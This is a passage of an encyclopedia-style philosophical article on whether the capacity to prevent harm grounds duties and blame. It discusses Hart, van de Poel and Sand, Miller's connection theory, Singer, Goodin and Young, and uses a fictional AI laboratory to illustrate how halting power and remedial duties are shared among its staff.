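# Capacity to prevent harm as a ground for responsibility and blame

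## What does it mean to hold people responsible according to their power?

In moral philosophy, the capacity to prevent a harm is one possible ground for holding someone responsible for it. Marvel's Spider-Man comics made the proverb "with great power comes great responsibility" famous, but politicians had voiced the idea long before. Winston Churchill, then a junior minister at the Colonial Office, stated it unusually precisely in a Commons debate on the treatment of Africans in the South African colonies. According to Hansard (1906), the official record of Parliament, he called it a general principle that Britain's responsibility was "directly proportionate to our power", so that it had no responsibility where it had no power.

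The principle matters most where power is uneven, as it is today in companies that build artificial intelligence. A chief executive and a few senior researchers can stop work that junior staff cannot. If that work ends in harm, people will ask whether those who could have stopped it deserve more blame than their own part in it would suggest. Any answer depends on what "responsible" means, and English speakers use the word in several senses.

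### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship to show that "responsible" is ambiguous. In the story, the word and its relatives refer to the captain's duties, the cause of the sinking, his liability and his competence. Hart called these senses role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, a classification that *Hart on Responsibility* examines critically. Later writers have divided the word differently, and the most useful division for questions about power is into causal, backward-looking, forward-looking and role responsibility.

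Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought that outcome about. A faulty gasket can be responsible for a car's breakdown in this sense, to take an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, but no one blames the gasket. People can be responsible in this sense too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may still not be to blame for it. When several people cause a harm together, a person's causal share is the part of the harm credited to their contribution. The size of that share depends on how one measures contributions, so anyone who states a share also needs to state the method.

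Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened, and blame is its most familiar form. In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) imagines a party guest who knocks over the host's expensive vase out of malice, and whom the host and other guests may fairly resent. Blame is the judgement that a person did wrong, or wrongly failed to act, without an adequate excuse, and it comes in degrees. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) point out that a person can be a proper target of blame even if nobody blames her, and even if blaming her would be undesirable.

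Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to ensure that something happens or does not happen, and a person can have it without being at fault. Suppose a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he owes the owner some compensation, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could have avoided the risk altogether only by staying out of the shop, and one can accept the duty to pay while denying that he is to blame. Such a duty is a remedial responsibility when it falls on some agents rather than everyone and its aim is to put a bad situation right. The term comes from the political philosopher David Miller, whose connection theory treats capacity as one of several links that can place the duty on a particular agent.

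Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. Tognazzini's example is his own duty, as a new father, to help care for his child. Role duties mostly concern future actions, so this sense overlaps with the previous one, but the role also explains why the duty falls on him rather than on a neighbour.

The different senses of responsibility are connected. The philosopher Nicole Vincent, whose classification the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) summarises, argues that causation alone never settles who should answer for an outcome. Outcomes have many causes, so singling one out requires a good reason, and people's duties provide it. When a ship sinks, the storm, the hull and the captain may all have contributed, but people single out the captain because keeping the ship safe was his job.

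### Capacity, halting and preventing

Capacity is what an agent is able to do about a harm, given her means, opportunity and knowledge. A neighbour who owns a ladder, is at home when a fire starts and notices the smoke can help in a way that a neighbour who lacks any one of these cannot. Philosophers disagree about whether capacity also depends on how much the agent would have to risk or sacrifice. If the first neighbour could reach the window only at grave risk to her life, one could say either that she lacks the capacity to help or that she has it but has an excellent excuse for not using it.

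Hart and Vincent use "capacity" for something narrower, the mental abilities (rational thought, choice, voluntary decision) that a person needs in order to be responsible at all. A chief executive and a junior engineer will normally have these abilities equally but differ in authority. Cane (2016) argues in *Role Responsibility* that the responsibility of public, institutional roles rests on authority and power, not on physical and mental capacity. He is writing about public office, but a company post is relevantly similar because people lose its power when they leave it.

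Authority over a piece of work is still a long way from control over its results. The power to halt is authority or influence sufficient to stop a particular piece of work. The power to prevent is the ability to make the final harm less likely, allowing for what others would do. One can write it as a difference:

power to prevent = (probability of the harm if the person does not act) − (probability of the harm if the person acts)

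A case that van de Poel and Sand take from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson shows how much a person's power to halt his own contribution can differ from his power to prevent the harm. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour an amount of some substance into a lake, and two amounts are enough to poison it. Each can halt his own pouring whenever he likes, whatever the others do, but his power to prevent the harm depends on them. If the other two pour, the lake is poisonous whatever the third does, and his power to prevent the harm is zero. If only one of the others pours, the third person's restraint saves the lake, and his power to prevent the harm is as large as it can be. Intermediate cases depend on the probability that exactly one of the others pours. If each of them pours independently with probability 0.9, that probability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18.

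A well-known theory of control, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires roughly that the outcome would have been different had the agent acted differently. By that test, none of the three is responsible for the poisoned lake, because no one of them made the difference. Van de Poel and Sand think this is plainly wrong and are inclined to hold all three equally responsible. They suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the agent's act or omission makes a difference in at least one possible scenario, and concede that it may be too weak. Their argument rests on an intuition about one case, though a widely shared one. Even if they are right, nearly every contributor passes their test, so it cannot rank contributors by their power.

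Van de Poel and Sand set a different standard for duties. They argue that an agent can have a duty to bring about an outcome without being able to ensure it, because strictly ensuring an outcome means being able to realise it under all possible external conditions, which is far more than people expect of anyone in charge. They propose two conditions as a first approximation. The agent must know at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome, and she must be able to monitor that process and intervene if necessary so that it leads to the outcome under normal circumstances. Such a duty therefore requires less than certainty but more than the power to halt the process, since the agent must be able to affect how things turn out.

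### Two readings of the maxim

"Greater power, greater responsibility" can mean that an agent who can do more about a harm has a duty to do more about it. It can also mean that, once the harm has happened, an agent who could have done more to prevent it deserves more blame.

Churchill's speech fits the duty reading. He was discussing how far Britain should intervene on behalf of Africans in its colonies, and he observed that its power to do so varied greatly from one colony to the next. He argued that Britain had greater power in South Africa, where it kept a large military force, and so had greater responsibility there. By his account, Britain also had hardly any responsibility where it had hardly any power to intervene, which a government can find convenient.

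Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install speed bumps or lower the speed limit, and it would be unreasonable for others to assign her the task of making the streets safe, which belongs to civil servants or the city council. If she runs for the council and wins, she gains some of the control she lacked, along with duties concerning traffic and many other matters that she never set out to take on.

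The duty reading is not self-evident, however. Vincent thinks that deciding which capacities bring duties and which incapacities excuse requires setting norms, so a person's power gives them a duty only if a moral standard connects the two.

Even if power adds duties, it does not follow that it adds blame. In another example from van de Poel and Sand, the director of a bus company has a forward-looking responsibility for the safety of the passengers. She must ensure that the company hires qualified drivers, instructs them to drive safely, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly. She has these duties, and the passengers do not, because of what she is in a position to do. If she has fulfilled them all and a storm then wrecks a bus and injures people, she is not to blame.

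A defender of the blame reading can answer that it applies only to people who fail in their duties. Suppose, then, that the director skips the yearly inspection of the fleet and a driver skips the morning check of his brakes, and that both know the risk and are equally careless. Someone who thinks blame depends on how badly a person neglected the duties she had can hold the two equally to blame, although the director had much more power and many more duties. If a forged maintenance report had deceived the director, the driver might deserve more blame. This view is consistent with the claim that power adds duties. It may be mistaken, since one can also hold that careless neglect is worse in a person who could have prevented more, but that claim needs its own argument. It is much harder to defend the view that power adds blame without adding duties, because blaming a person for an omission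 presupposes that she ought to have acted.

The two readings are easy to confuse because duty and blame often occur together. People tend to blame a captain for a shipwreck because they think he might have averted it had he taken his duty more seriously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the more people entrust someone with demanding roles, the more that person is exposed to blame. But being exposed to blame only means having more opportunities to earn it. A surgeon has far more of these than a hospital receptionist, yet a careful surgeon may go a whole career without earning any blame. Demanding roles can even reduce blame, because it is unfair to hold people fully responsible for failing at unrealistic duties.

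Goodin (2010), in *Apportioning responsibilities*, argues that accounts of who should do what divide responsibility among the participants in a joint endeavour better than accounts that start from blame. On an approach like his, power matters first for assigning tasks, and it affects blame, if at all, only when people neglect those tasks.

### A fictional laboratory

A fictional laboratory builds large AI models through training runs, long computations in which a model learns from data. Forty-nine people work on the runs. The table gives each person's stipulated share of the work and their power to halt a run.

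| Position | People | Share of the work, each | Power to halt a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | 10% | Can halt any run alone |
| Research lead | 3 | 15% | Can halt a run if any two of the three refuse |
| Engineer | 45 | 1% | None |

In a real company, nobody could measure these shares so precisely, and different methods would give different figures. Stipulating them separates the question of contribution from the question of power. With these figures, each research lead does more of the work than the chief executive but has less power to halt it.

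When many people cause a grave harm together, each person's causal share may be so small that blame in proportion to it would leave nobody seriously to blame. Causal share also does not reflect the fact that a few contributors could have prevented the whole harm. For both reasons, some people look beyond causal share when they assign blame.

The halting powers in the table apply only to the laboratory's own runs. A research lead who refuses alone cannot halt a run, though she may persuade a second lead to join her. An engineer with no power to halt a run may still make the harm less likely by finding and reporting a dangerous fault, and so has some power to prevent it. The chief executive can stop a run immediately, but if a rival company is about to train a similar model, the harm may happen anyway, and her power to prevent it may be slight.

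Under the standard that van de Poel and Sand propose, duties depend heavily on what counts as normal circumstances. For a bus company, a storm is clearly not normal. A competitor who presses on is an ordinary part of business. If his conduct counts as normal, the chief executive can have a duty to see to it that her own laboratory does not cause the harm, but hardly a duty to see to it that the harm never happens.

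## How does David Miller's connection theory use capacity?

The director of a bus company owes her passengers certain precautions because of her job, but many people in trouble have nobody whose job covers them. If a man collapses in the street, for example, half a dozen strangers could each help him. In *Distributing responsibilities*, Miller (2001) looked for principles for choosing among the possible helpers in such cases.

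Miller was mainly concerned with nations. The paper opens with Iraqi civilians under United Nations sanctions, as the chair of a panel discussion recalled in a recording from the University of Oxford (2010). At that event, the philosopher Joy Gordon attributed the collapse of Iraq's economy mainly to the sanctions, which added to the damage from the 1991 bombing, and stressed the United States' role in them. She also called the Iraqi government corrupt and not very effective at limiting the damage. People could accept all of this and still disagree about who should have brought relief, because the United States, the other Security Council members and Iraq's own government could each have done something, and each could say that the others should have acted.

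### Why someone has to be picked out

Miller starts from the view that some suffering is unacceptable whoever caused it. Thom Brooks, a persistent critic of the theory, reports in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (2011) that Miller finds it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, and concludes that we must hold some person or group responsible for relieving it.

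In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, a pair of lectures on who should bear the costs of limiting global warming, Miller (2008) calls holding everybody responsible a familiar trap. If the obligation falls on human beings collectively, no particular person or group has a definite task, and each can pass the obligation to someone else.

Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, cites studies which found that the more potential rescuers are present, the less likely anybody is to help. These findings suggest that a man who needs help in the street has a better chance with one passer-by than with six. People take each other's inaction as a sign that the problem is less serious than it looks, and as a guide to what is expected of them. Perhaps most importantly, nobody in particular would be responsible if the man died.

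Miller sees two ways to settle which bystander should do what. An authority, such as a police officer arriving on the scene, can give individuals specific tasks, if enough of them accept the officer's authority. Or the bystanders can share a norm that identifies which of them should take the lead. The connection theory is an attempt to describe the norms that could do this.

Miller takes it for granted that everyone who can do something about large-scale violations of human rights has a responsibility to do so. Someone who can do nothing is therefore excluded from the start, and the controversial question is how much capacity should count in choosing among the people who remain. Miller leaves open how much each must do, and he reserves the word "obligation" for the concrete requirement that exists once the extent and distribution of the responsibility are settled.

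### The capacity principle

In the 2001 paper, Miller examines causal responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity and community as possible principles for deciding who should help. Each gives a sensible answer in some cases, but his later work contains cases in which most of them fail. After an earthquake or a drought, no one has caused the shortage of food, so looking for a culprit is useless. In other cases the culprits may have died, which Miller regards as the first problem with charging countries for greenhouse gases they emitted generations ago. Leaving people to their own community fails when their government is starving or imprisoning them.

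Capacity seems a more promising ground for responsibility, because somebody can usually help. Under Miller's capacity principle, we should assign remedial responsibilities "according to the capacity of each agent to discharge them" (quoted in Ballivian's *The Capacity to Aid*, a blog post that criticises Miller's account of the principle). If a child is drowning off a crowded beach, the principle makes the strongest swimmer responsible for the rescue.

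This makes particular sense if several rescuers would get in each other's way. In other cases they do better together. Miller notes that if a river is fast but not too deep, the people on the bank could form a human chain, and what matters then is what they can do as a group. He thinks it is easier to escape responsibility when only one person should go in, because each bystander may reasonably believe that another is better qualified, but once a chain begins to form, it is hard to find a good reason not to join.

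Miller's main complaint about the capacity principle is that it "seems to blend together two different factors", effectiveness and cost. The strongest swimmer may be fearful, so that the rescue would distress him considerably, or he may dislike the attention that successful rescuers receive. Miller doubts that A is obviously the right choice if A is slightly stronger than B but would bear a much higher cost. He concludes that we must weigh effectiveness against cost before we can tell whose capacity is greatest in the morally relevant sense.

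He offers no formula, but a simple one shows what the weighing involves. Let *e* stand for each person's probability of success, *c* for the cost to that person, and *V* for the value of saving the child, in the same units as the cost. A is the better choice when

(*e* of A − *e* of B) × *V* > *c* of A − *c* of B

If A would succeed 95 times in 100 and B 90 times, A should swim unless his extra distress matters more than a five-point difference in the child's chance of survival, which it very rarely will. If both would certainly succeed, that difference is zero, and the one who would find the rescue less distressing should go, however much stronger the other is. I suspect Miller's example is persuasive because readers imagine that B is strong enough to save the child.

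Even with an agreed measure of capacity, there would be reasons not to assign responsibility by capacity alone, because capacity often depends on past choices. Switzerland has developed a system of national defence that is good for little else, and the German and Japanese constitutions place narrow limits on military activity. Miller mentions these countries to explain why states find it hard to share the burden of humanitarian intervention, but they also illustrate a problem with the capacity principle. If only capacity counted, the work would fall repeatedly on states that had built up strong armies, and others could avoid it by staying weak.

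The capacity principle also ignores how the bad situation came about. Suppose a factory pollutes a river, and a richer firm downstream could clean it up more easily. Under the capacity principle, the richer firm would be responsible for the cleanup. Miller thinks the rule that polluters should pay is sound in its own right, partly because it discourages pollution and partly because it treats people as agents responsible for their impact on the world.

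Miller's proposal for sharing the costs of climate change gives capacity a limited place. He separates societies in which poverty is endemic from those that have lifted their members out of it or could do so. Only the better-off societies must reduce their emissions to meet the agreed global ceiling, and they must do so at an equal cost per head, measured in economic growth forgone. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $20 in one of these countries and $50 in another, an equal sacrifice of $100 a head means cutting five tonnes a head in the first and two in the second. The country that can cut emissions more cheaply therefore cuts more, but bears the same cost per head.

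### Six connections

Miller developed the theory further in his book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). Dzah's master's thesis, *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (2017), lists the six factors that Miller considers there. *Distributing States' Duties* (2016), by the philosopher Stephanie Collins, also draws on the book and describes the factors as ways of connecting an agent to someone in need.

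Suppose a fisherman's boat sinks at its mooring and he can no longer feed his family. Various people could be connected to him, depending on what happened.

- Causal responsibility: a freak gust snapped a sound rope, and a sailor's dinghy drifted into the boat and holed it.
- Outcome responsibility: a neighbour dredged her own berth, carefully and with a permit, and the altered current wrecked the boat. The loss results from her decision, although she did nothing wrong.
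- Moral responsibility: a drunken skipper rammed the boat and is to blame for the loss.
- Benefit: a rival sells twice as much fish while the man is stuck ashore.
- Capacity: the owner of the harbour's only crane can raise the boat.
- Community: the fisherman has a brother, or belongs to a cooperative.

Of Miller's six connections, only moral responsibility includes blame. The crane owner may never have met the fisherman, and the rival may be sorry about his good luck, but Miller can still count them as possible helpers because his theory starts from the victim's condition. In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks quotes Miller as saying it is enough that we find it "morally unacceptable" to leave the deprived person to suffer.

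Miller explains the community connection with the example of a missing child. Anyone who can help with the search has a reason to help, but the child's parents have a further reason because the child is theirs. He thinks people likewise have additional reasons to help their compatriots. Brooks accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that it proves more than Miller wants, since members of a religion or profession can also share a valued identity that brings special duties.

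Of Miller's six connections, only capacity depends solely on what an agent can do now. The other five refer to what the agent did or received, or to a group it belongs to. This may be why some people who build on Miller prefer to combine capacity with another connection. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) bases the duties of affluent people partly on their capacity to help and partly on a special relationship to the problems in its title.

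### How to weigh the connections

Different connections may make different people responsible, and Miller does not rank the connections in a fixed order. He says that "there is no algorithm" for resolving such disputes and that we have to rely on our intuitions about the relative importance of the connections.

Collins adapts one of Miller's examples to show how this might work. A member of a mountaineering team is injured and needs help to get down. If the injury is serious, perhaps the strongest member should go with him, in case he needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend on the team may be the right companion. If a teammate caused the injury, she may owe him the help as recompense.

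Connections can also add up. Suppose the teammate who caused the injury is the man's sister and is very strong. Causation, association and capacity then all count in favour of choosing her. Each counts for less when it is weaker: worn shoes and slippery rocks may have contributed to the accident, brother and sister may have been estranged for years, and she may be only slightly stronger than the rest. Collins thinks that connections too weak to create a duty separately may still create one together. She also suggests that the burden of helping weakens some connections more than others. One can perhaps ask more of a person who is to blame for the injury than of someone who is merely strong.

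Other readers describe the weighing differently. Brooks takes Miller to hold that no connection is weightier than another. This could mean only that none always takes priority, which Collins could accept. Dzah goes further and reads Miller as weighing the six factors equally. That is hard to reconcile with Miller's denial that there is an algorithm, because adding up six equally weighted factors would be an algorithm.

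Equal weights are compatible with the mountaineering case, in which strength matters more when the injury is serious. Suppose that one scores each connection from 0 to 1 and adds the scores. When the injury is slight, the strongest climber and the friend can both do all that is needed, so each scores 1 for capacity, and the friendship decides who should go. When it is serious, the friend's capacity might fall to 0.2 while the strongest climber's stays at 1. If friendship adds 0.5, the friend reaches only 0.7, and the strongest climber should go. But the only justification for 0.5 is that it gives the expected answer, and nobody has shown how to measure friendship and strength on the same scale.

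Some critics want to give the theory more structure. Brooks proposed reformulating Miller's procedure in two tiers. Dzah makes capacity central, arguing that if a state that committed a historical injustice can no longer repair it, the responsibility passes to a group of other states that can. This seems right when the wrongdoer is destitute, but it would be much less attractive as a general rule, since a wrongdoer who can afford to pay should not be able to shift the cost to someone richer.

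### Can wrongdoers escape?

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory a state could be causally and morally responsible for suffering in another state and yet have no remedial responsibility for it. He adds that no international mechanism ensures that the state with the duty to help does so, or that the state responsible for the suffering has to answer for it.

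The theory does allow what the objection describes. If the climber who carelessly caused a serious injury is too weak to carry the victim, the duty to carry him falls on someone else. I know of no direct reply by Miller, but he does give some weight to past wrongs. In the 2007 paper he says that it may not be arbitrary for one state to bear more of the burden of an intervention if it has some historic responsibility for the violations, for example as a former colonial power that backed one side in what is now a civil war. But this is one consideration among several, and it does not guarantee that a wrongdoer will bear the burden.

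A better reply is to separate the urgent task from the question of who pays afterwards. Collins imagines five teenagers who do odd jobs together. While they are moving a heavy bookcase, one of them, Tim, is chatting instead of watching his footing. He stumbles, and the bookcase slides down the stairs and breaks a child's foot. All five should immediately lift as hard as they can, whoever was at fault. But Collins argues that if the group's duty rests purely on wrongdoing and only Tim did wrong, Tim should pay the whole medical bill. Dawn, who took great care on the stairs, has no reason to insure him against his own carelessness, and he would have less reason to watch his feet if he knew that his friends would pay.

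On this approach, a capable stranger can have a duty to rescue someone while the wrongdoer keeps a duty to bear the cost. Brooks's objection then matters most when the wrongdoer is unable or unwilling to pay. No theory can change his inability to pay, and if he is unwilling, the lack of a mechanism to make him pay seems a bigger problem than any flaw in the connections.

### Does cost reduce capacity?

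Ballivian objects to the role of cost in the capacity principle. He uses "capacity" to mean ability and opportunity. Fear reduces a swimmer's capacity to save a drowning child if it would make her freeze. If she would rescue the child just as reliably but suffer more in doing so, her capacity is the same as a calm swimmer's.

He supports this with two cases in which A and B can both save a drowning child. In one, A is less fit than B and would be exhausted and sore afterwards, but is just as likely to succeed. In the other, A is wearing work clothes that the water would ruin, and B is wearing a swimsuit. Ballivian's intuition is that in both cases A and B have the same capacity and equally strong obligations.

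He seems right about capacity, since ruining one's clothes does not make one a worse rescuer. The claim about obligations is less convincing. Each would have to go in if she were alone on the beach, but when both are there and only one needs to go, it seems reasonable to expect the one in the swimsuit to do it. Cost can therefore help to choose the rescuer without being part of anyone's capacity.

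There are further reasons to distinguish cost from capacity. If Collins is right that cost also weakens duties based on moral responsibility, though to a lesser extent, it cannot be merely an ingredient of capacity. In the 2007 paper, Miller also treats cost as a limit on the duty to rescue. On his view, a rescuer has no obligation to accept a risk as great as the one the victim faces, and he finds helpful the suggestion that she should accept the kind of risk she already runs in daily life, such as crossing a road. This limit applies to strong and weak swimmers alike.

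The definition of capacity matters for a chief executive whose board would dismiss her for halting a profitable project. If capacity depends partly on what a person would lose by acting, she is less able to halt the project than she appears from the company's rules. If it doesn't, she is fully able to halt it, and the threat of dismissal may or may not excuse her. The second description seems clearer because it separates what she can do from what others may reasonably ask of her.

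### What if intuitions disagree?

A harder problem for Miller is that the connections may not settle who should help. He wanted to stop possible helpers from passing the task to one another, but if they weigh the connections by intuition, each can stress whichever one points to somebody else. Miller observes something similar in international negotiations, where the parties tend to choose the principles of justice that best serve their interests. He thinks arguing about principles still helps because it rules out some proposals. For example, no country can expect others to see it as fair if it does nothing while they all act.

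Miller admits that his theory has limits when applied to humanitarian intervention. He mentions geographical proximity, cultural similarity, historic connection and special capacity as plausible norms for deciding who should intervene, but says that they sometimes conflict and that following them would spread the burden arbitrarily. He approves of the political theorist Michael Walzer's maxim "who can, should", but uses it mainly to argue against restricting who may intervene. The maxim does not settle which state must act when several could and none wants to.

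The result is what Miller calls a protection gap, in which some people can legitimately demand protection but everyone who might protect them can legitimately refuse because protecting them would be too burdensome. He insists that the victims do not lose their rights merely because nobody has a duty to rescue them. This is in tension with his view that we must hold somebody responsible for suffering that can be remedied. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to say that we must look for someone we can reasonably ask to help, though there may be no such person.

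Diffused responsibility should be easier to overcome within an organisation. Miller's other remedy was an authority that assigns tasks. States largely lack one, but a company has one and can decide in advance who must act on a safety warning.

### The laboratory again

Suppose the fictional laboratory releases a model that corrupts several hospitals' records, and patients go without treatment they need. The laboratory made no plans for this, so the staff have to work out who should do what. The table shows some connections between the staff and the patients, along with a few other stipulated facts.

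| Connection | Chief executive | Each research lead | Each engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | 10% of the work | 15% of the work | 1% of the work |
| Benefit | Large bonus from the release | Small bonus | Salary only |
| Capacity | Can withdraw the model and pay for repairs | Can direct staff to look for the fault | One engineer knows how to repair the records |

What matters here is who can help the patients now. The power to halt a training run is no longer much use, since the run ended months ago. The chief executive is still an obvious choice, because her authority also lets her withdraw the model. But the one engineer who knows how to repair the records may have the most urgent duty, despite having done 1% of the work and having no power to halt anything.

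If the run were still under way and clearly dangerous, the remedy would be to halt it. The chief executive would then be like the strongest swimmer. The research leads, who can halt a run only if two of the three refuse, would be more like the people forming a chain. Once one has refused, a second has little excuse for holding back. This stretches a theory about people already in need to cover people in danger, and it would take a separate argument to show that power creates duties before there is any harm to remedy.

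Collins first divides the cost of a group's duty among the sources of the duty according to their weight, and then divides each part among the group's members according to how far that source applies to them. Suppose the repairs cost $900,000, the staff must bear the cost themselves, and causal contribution counts twice as much as capacity to pay. Suppose also that the chief executive has 60% of the staff's combined capacity to pay, each research lead has 10%, and the 45 engineers share the remaining 10%.

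| Position | For contribution | For capacity | Total | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $60,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 | 26.7% |
| Each research lead | $90,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | 13.3% |
| Each engineer | $6,000 | $667 | $6,667 | 0.7% |

The chief executive did 10% of the work and pays nearly 27% of the cost, although the calculation does not imply that she did anything wrong. The exact figure means little because it depends on the weights, which Miller would leave to intuition.

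Blame can affect the result only through the connection of moral responsibility, which the calculation left out. Suppose an engineer had warned the chief executive about the fault and she released the model anyway. If we first decided, on other grounds, that she was to blame for the harm, that judgement would strengthen her duty to the patients and might justify charging her far more. If nobody could have discovered the fault, she would have no moral responsibility for the harm, but she would still have a duty to withdraw the model because she can. If she refused, she may deserve blame for refusing, which is a separate wrong from causing the harm.

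The size of a person's remedial duty does not show how much blame she deserves for the original harm. If she was at fault, inferring blame from the duty would count her fault twice, because her fault has already increased the duty. If she was not at fault, the inference would treat her ability to help as evidence that she was to blame.

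## Why might power itself create a duty to prevent harm?

Miller's theory starts from people who are already suffering, so applying it to a dangerous training run took some stretching. Other philosophers start from the ability to prevent harm, and their arguments cover people in danger as well as they cover people in need. They disagree about whether that ability is enough to create a duty or only determines how much someone who is already involved must do.

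### Singer's rescue principle

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that if people have the power to prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. A milder version of the principle requires them to act only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, although it will muddy his clothes. Singer applied the principle to East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees by November 1971. He put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million and the total aid so far at about £65 million. Singer thinks even the milder version shows that people in rich countries do wrong when they buy clothes they do not need instead of giving the money to famine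 relief.

On both versions, the reason for the duty is how bad the harm would be, and power determines who has the duty. Something like Churchill's principle follows, because if everyone ought to prevent as much suffering as they can at a tolerable sacrifice, those who can prevent more ought to prevent more.

Singer denies that a person's duty shrinks because many others could also help. Someone might argue that if everyone in his circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so he need not give more than £5. Singer rejects this argument because most people will not in fact give. But he accepts that other people's actual conduct matters. Those who give later, knowing how much has already come in, need only make up the shortfall. A bystander may therefore have an excuse if others are already helping.

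The usual complaint about Singer's principle is that it demands too much. He accepts that, given present conditions in much of the world, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and he sees this as a criticism of ordinary standards. The complaint has little force when someone can prevent a disaster by giving an order. The problem Miller described is more relevant, since a duty that falls on everyone doesn't settle who should act. This matters less for famine relief, where each gift adds to the others, than on a crowded beach, where one swimmer is enough for a rescue.

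### Vulnerability, cost and last resort

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argues that if someone's interests are vulnerable to your actions and choices, you have a special responsibility to protect them. The strength of this responsibility depends on how much you can affect them. He uses this to explain duties that people usually trace to promises or family ties, such as parents' duty to care for their baby, who depends on them more than on anyone else.

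Goodin's measure of vulnerability is close to a measure of the power to prevent harm. A drowning child depends entirely on the only swimmer on the beach, but much less on that swimmer if five others are about to dive in. Goodin also extends the idea to groups. None of the three research leads in the fictional laboratory can halt a run alone, but the people a dangerous run threatens are vulnerable to the three together. On Goodin's view, such a group has a responsibility to organise itself so that it can protect them. So a lead who says that her own refusal would change nothing still has to explain why she never spoke to the other two.

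But vulnerability is not enough to create a duty. A man who will be heartbroken if a woman refuses to marry him is very vulnerable to her choice, yet she has no duty to accept him. A defender of the view can limit it to vital interests such as life and health, which covers most of the harms at issue here. Even so, the example shows that we cannot derive a duty from the ability to affect someone without also judging what that person can reasonably claim.

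The philosopher Leif Wenar, in a 2007 essay on responsibility for severe poverty, proposes that the duty to avert a threat falls on whoever can do so with the least burden. This rule is appealing because it protects people without wasting effort. A driver can fasten his own seat belt more easily than anyone else can do it for him, and parents can feed a toddler more easily than a social worker visiting three times a day. If the person who could help most easily refuses, the duty passes to whoever could help next most easily.

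Assigning the duty to whoever can prevent harm most easily is not always fair. If a doctor lives beside a dangerous bend, she can treat the victims of every crash there more easily than anyone else, and after a few years she may reasonably ask why the work is always hers. The rest of the village could solve this by paying her. Under both this rule and the capacity principle, how the threat arose makes no difference to who must act, and that problem is harder to fix.

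The Kew Gardens principles combine several of these ideas. They take their name from the part of New York where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched or listened and done nothing, a figure that later researchers found to be badly exaggerated. John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann drew on the case in *The Ethical Investor* (1972), a book about what universities should do when they own shares in companies that cause harm. They held that someone who did not cause a harm has a stronger duty to act on it when four conditions are met:

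- Need: something important is at stake for the victim.
- Proximity: the person is close to the situation, which mostly means that she knows about it.
- Capability: she can do something about it without disproportionate cost to herself.
- Last resort: nobody else is likely to help.

The condition of last resort tells people when to step forward and when to leave the matter to others, which Singer's principle did not. But to apply it, people have to guess what others will do, which is risky in a crowd, as the studies Miller cites suggest. The condition works best where people can find out instead of guessing, which is usually possible for colleagues but often not for strangers at their windows. For shareholders, the hard question is usually whether they are capable of preventing harm, since they have to work through managers who may ignore them. Current business standards address a similar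 problem using the term "leverage", which means the ability to change the conduct of another party that is causing harm.

### Young's social connection model

These accounts work best when there is an identifiable rescuer and rescue. The political theorist Iris Marion Young was interested in harms that have neither. Her best-known example is Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a shopping mall and is about to become homeless. Her rent has gone up, her wages have not, childcare is expensive, and the flats she can afford are too far from her job. A landlord or an official may have treated her badly, but Young thinks such wrongs do not fully explain her situation, which comes mostly from many people pursuing their own interests within accepted rules. Young calls this structural injustice, in which ordinary social processes put large groups of people under threat of domination or deprivation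 while giving others power and wealth.

Young (2005) argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that people bear responsibility for structural injustice because their actions contribute to the processes that produce it. She calls this the social connection model, and her main example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and the workers who sewed the clothes often received less than 6% of the retail price. Factory owners could say, often truthfully, that they were close to insolvency and would lose their orders if they paid more. On Young's view, the retailer, the factory owner and the shopper all share responsibility for the workers' conditions, and because none of them can meet it alone, each has to join with others to change the rules and practices of the trade.

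This leaves open how much each participant should do, and Young took up that question in *Responsibility for Justice*, which appeared in 2011, after her death. She offered four parameters for people to use in thinking about their own position. In a magazine essay, McKeown (2022), in *Responsibility*, glosses them briefly, and the clothing trade illustrates each:

- Power is the capacity to change the injustice. A retailer that places large orders has more of it than a shopper.
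- Privilege is how much a person benefits from the injustice. A well-off shopper gains from cheap clothes and can more easily afford to buy clothes made under decent conditions.
- Interest is how far the injustice affects a person, or how much she cares about it. The workers have the greatest interest in better conditions, so they too share the responsibility to seek change.
- Collective ability is membership of an organisation that could make a difference. American students who opposed sweatshops in the late 1990s used their universities, which had more influence over the trade than individual shoppers.

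The parameters often conflict. The workers have a strong interest in change but little power to achieve it, while the retailer's directors have the power but a financial interest in leaving things as they are. Young gives no method for combining the four parameters. She meant them to guide people who cannot fight every injustice they are connected to, and people keep some discretion about where to put their effort.

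Power therefore has a smaller role for Young than for Singer. She calls the power to influence unjust processes an important factor in how much responsibility a person has, but a person becomes responsible by taking part in those processes. Under this model, the retailer's director owes more than the shopper, and someone with no connection to the trade owes nothing, however powerful he is.

### Why Young keeps blame out

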